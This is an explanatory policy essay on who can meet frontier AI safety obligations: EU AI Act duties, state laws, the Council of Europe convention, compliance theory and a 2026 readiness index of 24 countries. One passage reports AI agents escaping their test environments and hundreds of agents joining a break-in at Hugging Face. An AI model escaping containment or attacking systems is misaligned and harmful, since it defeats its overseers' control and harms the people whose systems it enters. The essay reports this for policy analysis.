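# Finding out which states and developers cannot meet frontier AI safety obligations, and getting help to them

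## What the obligations are and what it takes to meet them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them. Frontier AI safety obligations are duties to assess, reduce, report or supervise severe risks from this technology, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Governments impose some of these duties by law, and developers accept others through public promises. The few richest developers can usually carry out their duties. It is much less certain that newer developers can, or that governments can check the developers' work.

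One duty in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act illustrates how hard these obligations are to meet. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art" and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Much of this work consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could carry out severely harmful acts or give serious help with them.

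Suppose a young company trains such a model and sells it in Europe. To test whether the model helps with biological weapons, the company needs a specialist who knows which steps in making a pathogen are hard and can write questions about them. It also needs engineers who can keep the model from refusing and get it to answer as well as it can, and someone who can judge from the answers whether the model would help a novice get further. The company has forty engineers who are good at training models, but nobody who can do any of this. Even if it sincerely wants to comply, it may have only a weak test to send to the regulator in Brussels. If the regulator has no biologist either, neither of them can tell that the test is weak.

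A party's capacity gap is the difference between what an obligation requires and what the party could do if it tried. The size of the gap depends on the obligation, so this section describes the obligations first.

### Who owes what in late 2026

| Obligation | Who owes it | Does it bind? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
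| California, SB 53: publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on the largest | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act: similar duties to California's | Large frontier developers | Yes, once in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, frontier AI law | Frontier developers | State statute | Passed in 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act: assess and reduce risks over the system's life | Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing | Yes, with an initial grace period on fines | 22 January 2026 |
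| Seoul commitments: publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Companies that signed | No | May 2024; frameworks due February 2025 |
| Council of Europe AI convention: general risk management and oversight | States that ratify | Not yet in force | No date |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

The laws set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold now under review. California and South Korea set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. A mid-sized developer can therefore have obligations under the European law but not the other two, and mid-sized developers are also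 the most likely to lack a biologist. Models on the European market before August 2025 are subject to special transitional rules, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

The Commission could not enforce the European duties during the first year they applied. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Providers may use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

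Almost all the obligations in the table fall on developers. States mainly have to supervise, and even that duty is limited. In the EU, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, so a small member state does not have to examine a frontier model itself. A government outside the EU has such a duty only if it passes a law creating one.

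### What the treaty asks of states

No treaty in force obliges states to meet safety standards specific to frontier AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024). The Council is a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the convention a landmark because it legally binds the states that ratify it, whereas earlier international texts on AI were not binding.

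The convention can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, consent to be bound. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", found that only the EU had ratified it by late September. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before January 2027. Signatories already have a more limited duty under the general law of treaties to avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose.

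If the convention enters into force, Article 16 will require each party to keep measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including, "where appropriate", testing before first use. The text does not mention training compute, dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The Council of Europe describes the convention as "essentially technology-neutral". The convention also excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use. The research exemption matters a good deal because developers do much of their dangerous-capability testing before release.

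Parties also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records that the EU declared it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, while Ukraine opted for other measures. For frontier developers in Europe, the convention's principles therefore apply through the AI Act.

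One provision, Article 26, does bear directly on capacity. It requires each party to have independent oversight bodies with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". A state that ratified and then staffed its oversight body with only two lawyers would arguably be in breach. Article 25 encourages parties to help states outside the convention act consistently with it and join it, but does not require them to, and it provides no fund or procedure for doing so.

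### Five parts of capacity

Article 26's phrase is a decent start on defining capacity, but it is too coarse for deciding what help to send. A more useful breakdown has five parts: legal powers, skilled staff, money and computing, access to models, and information.

A government needs legal powers to make developers cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers the AI Office gained in August. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and request access to it, including to source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. Providers that do not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A government without such powers can only read what a developer chooses to publish and ask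 for more. Within a firm, the safety team may similarly lack the authority to delay a release when it finds a problem. The law can also limit a firm's own testing, since a serious test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge may need classified information that a private company cannot hold without its government's consent.

Regulators need capable staff to use their powers. Christoph judged in May 2026 that the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk was small and that the pool of qualified independent evaluators was "thinner still". He cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, however, states that the Office has established the structures and competencies it needs, and the headline of Politis'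 *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is hiring. The Commission may be right, but if staffing is a concern for a regulator that covers the whole EU, a small state acting alone is unlikely to find the task easy.

The shortage is structural because a few private companies, mostly American, hold most of the safety expertise, as Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) observed in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. A government that wants evaluators has to hire from the firms it supervises, or train its own people and try to keep them. A firm's shortage may not be visible from outside, because it can have excellent machine-learning engineers but no virologist or professional hacker. Hausenloy and Dennis add that no evaluation can prove a model safe, because some capabilities are discovered only after release.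 Competent staff therefore have to be able to identify what a test missed, which is harder than running it.

Money and computing power limit how thoroughly regulators and developers can test a model. A model may fail at a harmful task nineteen times and succeed on the twentieth, so a regulator that can afford only ten attempts will underestimate what a patient attacker could get out of it. Developers need the same chips for evaluations and for the next training run, and a poor firm will use them for training. This problem is likely to spread as training gets cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that holds even roughly, capabilities that only the richest companies can afford today will reach companies with much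 smaller safety budgets.

A well-funded and well-staffed government may still have access only to the public version of a model. That version refuses many dangerous requests, so tests of it can miss what the model could do if somebody removed the safeguards. Testers need a version with fewer safeguards, and often some view of the model's internal workings. Ho and colleagues note that developers restrict access partly to stop competitors from imitating their models, so the obstacle is commercial as well as legal. Firms can also lack access. A company that adapts another developer's model through an online interface can change how the model behaves without being able to inspect it.

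The last part is information about what models are doing once they are running. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports remarks that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made in autumn 2026 after agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had escaped their test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virkkunen said that companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The regulator therefore lacked information partly because the companies lacked it, and a stricter reporting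 duty would not by itself fix that.

In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding European duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing use and evaluation results. Their campaign for stricter enforcement is a reason to discount their argument a little, but the Commission's own difficulty with the incident reports gives it some support.

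These five parts do not substitute well for one another. The AI Office has strong powers and a legal right of access, but may still be short of people. A rich developer can hire every specialist it wants and still lose track of what its own AI agents are doing. Outsiders can lend experts, pay for computing and share monitoring tools, but only a legislature can grant legal powers, and access has to come from the developer or from a law that compels it. Giving money to a regulator that lacks the right to ask questions will therefore do little good.

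### Capacity to use AI is something else

Most of what governments and international organisations call "AI capacity-building" is meant to help countries use AI rather than meet safety obligations. It pays for data centres, internet connections, digital skills and support for local companies. A health ministry with all of these could run an excellent diagnostic service and still be unable to judge whether a developer's biological weapons evaluation was any good.

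Ho and colleagues assign two of the jobs they list to different international institutions. One is to distribute AI and enable access to it through education, infrastructure and help for local business, and the other is to support the implementation of safety standards. But the convention's Article 20 combines them in a single sentence, which calls for digital literacy for the whole population and expert skills for those who assess and mitigate risks. A government could therefore report a lot of activity under that article without training any evaluators.

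The two aims overlap somewhat. The same computing can run a chatbot or a safety test, and a country with no machine-learning graduates will struggle to hire evaluators. But the aims can also conflict. Ho and colleagues warn that a body spreading powerful general-purpose systems might spread dangerous capabilities with them. If a country gains access to frontier models faster than it learns to supervise them, the help may widen its capacity gap.

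### The idea of one body that sets rules and helps with them

In 2023 Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlined an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international safety standards, help states and developers put them into practice, and possibly monitor compliance. They argued for combining the first two functions because national regulators would not each have to work out the necessary safety rules alone, and would then get help building regimes that meet the common standards. Assistance may also give hesitant states a reason to join. Their models for the organization include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

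They acknowledged that international standard-setting is slow while AI advances quickly. Monitoring can range from self-reporting to inspecting data centres, and more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on. A small group of like-minded states could move sooner, but this would make it harder to bring in other states later.

Hausenloy and Dennis, writing for the United Nations University, doubted that the UN should try to be a technical regulator, since it has so little technical capacity. They wanted it to build norms and consensus, support regulation in countries that lack capacity, and create settings where developers pass knowledge to regulators. But a body that cannot evaluate a frontier model is poorly placed to teach others to do it, so the proposal works best if the UN acts as a broker, finding expertise elsewhere and bringing it to the governments that need it.

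The disagreement is largely about whether the helper must be an expert itself. Nobody has tested this, because no international body yet has the full mandate to set frontier safety standards, help parties meet them and check the results. The AI Office comes closest. It enforces binding rules and holds technical compliance dialogues to support providers' efforts, but its remit covers the EU market and it has no mandate to build up other governments' capacity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on shared evaluation methods but has no authority to give orders; Christoph lists Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU among its members. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and in November 2026 the open letter was still calling on European leaders to back it.

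## Telling inability from unwillingness

Suppose two AI companies send EU regulators equally weak tests of whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. One has nobody who could write a better test. The other could easily hire a biologist but would rather spend the money on training its next model. Lending each company a biologist fixes the problem only at the one that lacked the expertise. The unwilling company will ignore the advice, wasting months of the biologist's time that somebody else needed. A fine may persuade the unwilling company that hiring is cheaper than paying, but it leaves the unable company with less money to hire anyone.

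Inability and unwillingness are often mixed, and which one explains a failure can depend on whose choices one looks at. A regulator may be unable to do its job because parliament was unwilling to fund more than two inspectors. Training those inspectors will help a little, but it won't increase the budget.

### The case for help

Scholars of international law and politics have long argued about why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made the classic case for help, known as the managerial theory. It runs roughly as follows:

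1. States generally intend to keep the agreements they sign.
2. Few breaches are therefore deliberate.
3. Most come from unclear rules, limited capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy.
4. Punishment cures none of these, and it is expensive and hard to organise.
5. Clearer rules, assistance and openness therefore usually work better than punishment.

Chayes and Chayes treat the intention to comply as a working assumption because they think nobody can measure how well states keep treaties in general. They find it plausible because busy officials follow existing rules by default, states can refuse to sign treaties that do not suit them, and officials mostly feel they ought to obey the law. These reasons apply only partly to AI developers. A company that signed the Seoul commitments chose its obligations much as a state does, but a company under the EU AI Act did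 not, and its rivals gain whenever it delays a release.

The claim that deliberate breaches are rare has rather thin support. Chayes and Chayes appeal to general familiarity with foreign affairs and to a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. Keohane searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which there was a serious question of whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. His survey covers only one country, so it is weak evidence about others.

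They are more convincing on the innocent causes of apparent violations. Negotiators often settle for vague words because they cannot agree on precise ones. The EU AI Act is similarly vague in requiring evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given test qualifies. Timing can also make a party look noncompliant. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union spread its nuclear cuts over seven years, so an early count could be far above the final limit even if neither side had broken the treaty.

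Some duties take more capacity to meet than others. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur dioxide emissions is much harder because the government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, scientists, officials and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ones. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical assistance. Rich states also fall short. UN inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had the will and the means to control such exports.

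To supervise frontier AI, a government has to change what private companies do, as it does to cut sulphur dioxide emissions. Holding back a model is more like refraining from a nuclear test. A developer that cannot test its model properly can still decide not to release it, so inability may excuse the weak testing but not the release.

Chayes and Chayes reserve coercion for egregious cases, which they think persuasion and help can expose by removing every innocent explanation. Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. A missile defence treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, but this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. After years of argument, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Washington had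 tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, so persuasion did not achieve this alone.

### The case for punishment

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states mostly comply, and do so with little enforcement, but denies that this makes enforcement unimportant.

They imagine a school board member who has cut music budgets and whose orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that kept its funding, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid ones they expect members to violate. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties require little.

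Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They show why it matters with a model of two countries that would each charge 100 percent tariffs without an agreement. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened punishment, a return to high tariffs, must last longer. A 5 percent cut needs a punishment of two periods, and even a permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and interest rate, but the same pressure should exist wherever a party can profit from cheating while others comply.

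Help would not have prevented some treaty violations. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, the United States converted two warships into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and Japan and Italy built cruisers 20 percent larger than they had announced. All three navies knew how to measure a ship's tonnage. In fisheries, the main violators were often developed states that could have monitored their catches but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others ignored the rules. Political leaders may also gain more from protecting an industry during a recession than they would lose from any credible penalty, and technical assistance does not change that incentive.

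Frontier AI safety obligations vary greatly in depth. Publishing a safety framework takes little effort for a developer that already has one. Delaying a finished model for two months because of a bad test result could lose the developer a good deal of business. If Downs and colleagues are right, a developer's good record of publishing documents is weak evidence that it will hold back a model.

Both camps cite the history of oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but the limits worked poorly because nobody could easily check what captains did at sea. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships discharge. Compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stress that authorities could easily monitor the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out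 that ports could also detain ships without the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since port officials cannot detain a ship for a breach they cannot detect. AI rules could likewise require steps that outsiders can check, such as giving an independent evaluator access to a model before release.

### What later studies found

The European Union is a good place to study the dispute because its members share a body of law and a court. Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, tested explanations from both theories, and a third based on legitimacy, on more than 6,300 violations of European law. Politically powerful members broke the law most, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Efficient administration improved the record of powerful states too. Both theories therefore explain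 part of the pattern, although the data include only breaches that somebody noticed. Börzel (2021), in *Why noncompliance*, added political controversy around the EU as a factor.

Governments also differ in how they respond when caught in a breach. According to Börzel (2012), Portugal tends to settle cases early, while Italy and Belgium let them run on and fail to comply even after the European Court of Justice has ruled against them twice. That looks like unwillingness, though a divided or very slow government could behave the same way. Mbaye (2010) studied nearly forty years of European cases and found that court proceedings can overcome a lack of political will, but that structural difficulties within countries also contribute to breaches.

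Norway fits neither theory well. It fell far short of its 2010 target for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, under a European agreement. Inability is a poor explanation, because ministers had early warnings and knew of affordable measures, while other parts of the government promoted oil and gas production. Yet Tveit (2018) points out in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* that Norway did introduce a tax on the emissions in 2007, too late to meet the deadline, and that its policies do not match what the enforcement theory predicts either.

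The broadest evidence somewhat favours enforcement. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, and they also name treaties with enforcement mechanisms as an exception to the general failure. But a treaty can fail even when states obey it. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling agreement complied fully with their quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The review is therefore better evidence that treaties need enforcement than that most violators are unwilling to comply.

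### Four tests of cause

A regulator cannot settle an individual case from these averages. It can, however, apply some rules of thumb.

One way to tell inability from unwillingness is to compare a party with similar ones. If five developers with similar revenue and staff produce competent biological evaluations and a sixth does not, its claim that it can't is less believable. The comparison fails if the companies differ in something less visible, such as whether they can find a specialist with the necessary security clearance. It can also mislead when the whole group breaks the rules. Fishing states broke the same rules together, and it would have been wrong to infer that none of them was able to count its catch.

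The party's spending on similar tasks is often more revealing. A developer that pays a large security team to protect its customer database, but nobody to protect its model weights, evidently knows how to buy security. Norway would have looked unwilling on this test, because its administration supported the oil industry capably. But money and skill do not always transfer. Excellent machine-learning engineers cannot write good questions about viruses, and a health ministry may have a large AI budget that it cannot legally spend on evaluators. A party that spends nothing on similar tasks may be either poor or indifferent.

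A specific offer of help is a useful test of whether a party is unable or unwilling to comply. A general offer of "capacity-building" is a poor test, because a party that wants to delay can accept it and attend workshops without committing to much. A better offer would be two biologists for six weeks, starting in March, provided that the company gives them a version of the model with fewer safeguards. A company that wants to comply has good reason to accept, but it may still refuse because it fears that the biologists will pass its secrets to a competitor. A government may refuse because it distrusts the country making the offer. If the party can choose among several helpers, distrust is less likely to explain a refusal.

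The regulator can also check whether performance changes once help arrives. If the tests improve after the biologists start work, the lack of biologists was probably part of the problem. If nothing has changed after a year, the regulator can reasonably suspect unwillingness, but the help may have been poor or addressed the wrong problem. Training, for example, does little for an inspector who has no legal right to see the model. Improvement doesn't prove inability either, because a new fine may have taken effect in the same month, or the company may have been able to afford a biologist all along and let somebody else pay.

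The tests are most informative when their results point to the same conclusion. A rich developer that lags behind its peers, spends freely on related problems and refuses help from three different sources is probably unwilling, even though each fact alone has an innocent explanation.

### Why a party might hide a gap, or invent one

The party itself holds much of the evidence for these tests, and it may prefer to keep quiet. A small model shows when. Let H be the value of the help that a party receives if it discloses a gap, and P the penalty it fears. After disclosure it suffers the penalty with probability p. If it stays silent, somebody may find the gap anyway, and it suffers the penalty with probability q. On average, disclosure is worth H − pP and silence is worth −qP, so the party discloses if

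H − pP > −qP

This is the same as H > (p − q)P. The help must be worth more than the extra punishment the party expects for being honest. The example below uses invented numbers, H = 5 and P = 20.

| p | q | Value of disclosing | Value of silence | What the party does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 − 6 = −1 | −2 | Discloses |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −2 | Stays silent |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −6 | Discloses |

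With q at 0.1, the party stops disclosing when p passes 0.35. In the last row, better inspections raise the chance that somebody discovers a hidden gap, which makes silence less attractive even though disclosure is as risky as before. A larger penalty can discourage disclosure. In the top row, raising P from 20 to 30 makes disclosure worth −4 and silence −3, so the party stays silent. A regulator could avoid this by punishing deliberate concealment more heavily than the gap itself.

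The model leaves out reputation, competitors and the damage from an accident. It also assumes that the party knows about its gap. A company whose engineers have never talked to a virologist may believe that its weak test is a good one. No incentive to disclose will help with that, so someone outside the company has to check the test.

Other parties have a reason to claim that they lack capacity when they do not. Chayes and Chayes treat incapacity as something like a legal defence, so that if the other parties accept it, there is strictly speaking no violation. A developer that could comply today might ask for training and gain a year of sales, and a government might collect money for an inspectorate that it could have funded itself. World Trade Organization rules create this risk by letting poorer members postpone some customs reforms until they have received help.

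Treating parties gently when they admit a gap also makes false claims less risky. Helpers can discourage such claims by lending a biologist instead of sending cash, since a company with good biologists gains little from another. They can also have outsiders check the claim, set a date on which the excuse expires, or ask the claimant to contribute some of its own staff. The staff contribution has to be small for the poorest parties, or it will exclude the ones that most need help.

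### Separating the helper from the punisher

The model is also an argument for having one body give help and another punish. Disclosing adds s = p − q to the risk of punishment, so the party discloses if H > sP, which in the illustration means s must be below 0.25. If one office both helps and fines, its officials cannot easily forget a gap they learned about while helping, and s may be large. If a separate body gives the help and keeps what it learns confidential, s falls towards zero, and even modest help becomes worth asking for.

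The EU's AI Office currently holds technical dialogues to help developers comply, and it can also fine them. A developer that admitted in one of these dialogues that it had no biologist would be telling the body that can fine it. The Office might well be lenient, but the developer has to decide whether to admit the gap before knowing how the Office will respond.

One objection is that parties ignore help when they face no consequences for doing so. Rechtschaffen (2000) concluded that compliance with environmental law suffers without meaningful sanctions, although he also wanted more compliance assistance. Downs and colleagues cite a plan to protect the Mediterranean that had no meaningful restrictions on dumping and no enforcement, and under which pollution increased. In terms of the model, H is close to zero for a developer that does not want to test its models well, so confidential help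 will not change what it does.

That is a good reason not to rely on help alone, but one body can provide help while a separate one handles punishment. The enforcer needs its own inspectors and evidence, which also raise q and so encourage disclosure. In aviation, for example, a country's airlines can lose access to foreign markets after a poor safety assessment. For AI, the helper could work first, and the enforcer could act after a fixed date. By then, a party that has had suitable help can no longer claim that it lacked the means.

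If the helper and the enforcer are separate bodies, the enforcer will repeat some of the helper's work, and both will want to hire the same few evaluators. Confidentiality is also hard to defend if the helper finds that a company is about to release a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon. A narrow exception for imminent danger, announced in advance, would deal with such cases, but some parties would then disclose less.

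## The 2026 readiness assessment of 24 countries

Visiting all of the roughly two hundred countries would take years, so a helper that wants to apply these tests has to decide which to look at first. A readiness index is a quicker way to start. It compares countries against fixed indicators, usually using public documents, so a small team can produce one without travelling or asking any government's permission.

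The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses how well countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. That makes it closer to what a helper needs than most AI indexes, which cover AI in general. The conference is a Beijing-based body that holds a summit in Wuzhen, and it plans to publish a similar report every year (World Internet Conference, 2026). Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The writing group came from the conference and other institutions in Beijing, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. Readers may wonder about bias because China is one of the countries assessed, but the report prints its rules in full, so anyone who doubts a country's tier can look for the evidence and apply the rules again.

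### How a country gets its tiers

The assessors chose 24 countries and examined each in six areas, which they call dimensions:

- institutions and organisation
- technical safety, including research and the testing of models
- verification and compliance, which covers disclosure, incident reporting and outside checks
- monitoring of risks, with early warning and response to incidents
- accountability and ecosystem governance, which includes rules for AI agents, open models and supply chains
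- coordinated governance and capacity building, which is mostly international cooperation

The dimensions contain 22 secondary indicators, such as "safety research, risk modeling, and quantification capacity". Each has four to ten tertiary indicators, which are facts an assessor can mark "yes" or "no". There are 130 tertiary indicators in total, so assessing 24 countries meant answering 3,120 yes-or-no questions.

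The assessors used only public information, mainly laws, official announcements, membership lists and standards catalogues. They could use news stories to find evidence, but they based their judgments on primary sources. To count, laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026, and actions, such as an investigation or an emergency exercise, had to fall between January 2024 and that date. A rule counted as an AI rule only if it explicitly mentioned AI, so an ordinary cybersecurity law did not qualify. The assessors left out military uses.

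They then gave each country a tier of S (the highest), A, B, C or D on each secondary indicator. Each indicator has its own conditions for each tier. An assessor starts with the conditions for S and works down until the country meets a set of them. The number of "yes" answers does not determine the tier, because some facts matter more than others.

Suppose the assessors are rating a country called Maravia on indicator 2.1, safety research. Its government set up a small national safety laboratory in 2025, and its technology ministry has published a method for sorting AI systems by risk. The only other evidence the assessors find is two papers on AI safety by researchers at a private university.

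| Fact required by indicator 2.1 | Found in Maravia? |
|---|---|
| 2.1.1 National safety research body or programme | Yes |
| 2.1.2 Dedicated government funding for safety research | No |
| 2.1.3 Official method for assessing or classifying AI risks | Yes |
| 2.1.4 Safety or risk report by the government or a national institution since 2024 | No |
| 2.1.5 Safety research by domestic institutions since 2024 | Yes |
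| 2.1.6 Part in international safety research or joint evaluations | No |

Tier S requires the first four facts, and Maravia has only two of them. Tier A requires a research body, an official report, and either funding or a risk method. Maravia has no official report, so it does not qualify for Tier A either. Tier B requires only one of a research body, a risk method or an official report, so Maravia gets a B. A country with none of these gets a C if its researchers publish papers or work with foreign partners, and a D otherwise.

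Maravia would have moved up from B to A without hiring anybody if its laboratory had published a twenty-page report in July 2026, but publishing the same report in September would not have changed its rating.

The rules can also grade a country that funds safety research below one that does not. A government that has put a lot of money into safety research but has no laboratory, method, report or papers yet gets a D, unless the assessors treat the fund itself as a research programme. A country whose government spends nothing gets a C if one university team has published a paper. Somebody deciding where to send experienced researchers might well prefer the first country, which has the money but lacks the people.

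### What the assessors found

The World Internet Conference treats tiers S and A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows the share of assessments that reached either tier, along with the strongest and weakest indicator in each dimension.

| Dimension | Share in S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards: 16 of 24 countries | Government's own organisation and resources: 7 |
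| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Spotting and tracking risks: 16 | Registering and auditing AI systems: 6 |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies: 14 | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises: 7 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports: 10 | Incident reporting: 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research: 11 | Deployment controls: 5 |
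| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents: about a third | Data, supply chains and open models: 5 |

These percentages are shares of assessments, not of countries. Each country was assessed on four indicators for institutions and organisation, which gives 96 ratings across the 24 countries. About half of those ratings were S or A, but this does not mean that half the countries have strong institutions.

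The broad pattern is believable, because governments can write standards and attend international meetings fairly quickly, while testing models takes specialists, tools and sustained spending. But the strongest results are among the least relevant to frontier AI. To reach tier A for standards, a country needs a national AI standard, full membership of the international standards committee on AI, and one supporting arrangement such as a certification scheme. The national standard can be an exact copy of an international one. A government could meet these requirements without considering whether a model might help somebody make a biological weapon.

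Only five countries reached S or A for deployment controls, but more than five governments may be able to stop a dangerous model. Every route to tier A requires an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a government with excellent legal powers gets a B at best if it has had no occasion to use them. However, the assessors count decisions by data-protection and consumer authorities as regulatory action. An order against a chatbot that mishandled personal data could therefore help a country reach A, even if the officials who issued it know nothing about dangerous capabilities.

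Incident reporting has a similar problem. The six countries rated S or A have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and published records showing that an authority received or handled a specific AI incident. A regulator that handles reports in confidence may look the same as one that never receives any. The other eighteen countries may differ widely. One might have a channel and a legal duty but no published case, and perhaps needs only to publish a summary of its cases. Another might have none of the three and would need a law.

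The 13 high-income countries did well above the other 11 overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the poorest group, which consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The poorest group was especially weak in technical safety and accountability. However, its technical safety result is based on only twelve ratings, so if one country moved from B to A on one indicator, the group's share of A ratings would rise by eight percentage points.

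India also doesn't represent most lower-income countries well. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, point out that the capabilities of India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates differ enormously from those of Fiji or the Caribbean states. The assessment includes all three of the stronger countries but no Pacific or Caribbean island state. The assessors chose countries partly by how much public information was available. That was a sensible way to finish a first report, but it probably excluded many of the governments most likely to need help.

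The report gives no country totals and says that readers should not treat it as a ranking. A total would be of little use to anyone trying to help a country, though I expect some readers to see the omission as a weakness.

An overall score would place a country with an A for standards and a D for incident reporting somewhere in the middle, hiding a gap that somebody could fix. A chart of each country's tiers on the 22 indicators shows that gap. The comparison between income groups is cruder because it adds up tiers on unlike indicators as if they all mattered equally.

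### What public evidence leaves out

A "no" in the assessment means that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched. The report acknowledges this, and that some governments publish more than others and have better websites. Maravia might have a capable testing team inside its intelligence service and still get a "no" for every fact about evaluation. A helper who took those answers literally would offer training to a team that didn't need it.

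The opposite error is probably more common, since rules are much easier to see than skill. The assessors tried to avoid it by not accepting the adoption of a rule as proof that anybody had carried it out, and many of the higher tiers require a record of enforcement, an inspection or an exercise. This is a real improvement on counting strategies and laws, but a record that officials acted may not show whether they acted competently. A regulator could publish an evaluation that misses the most dangerous thing a model can do, and the country would still get a "yes".

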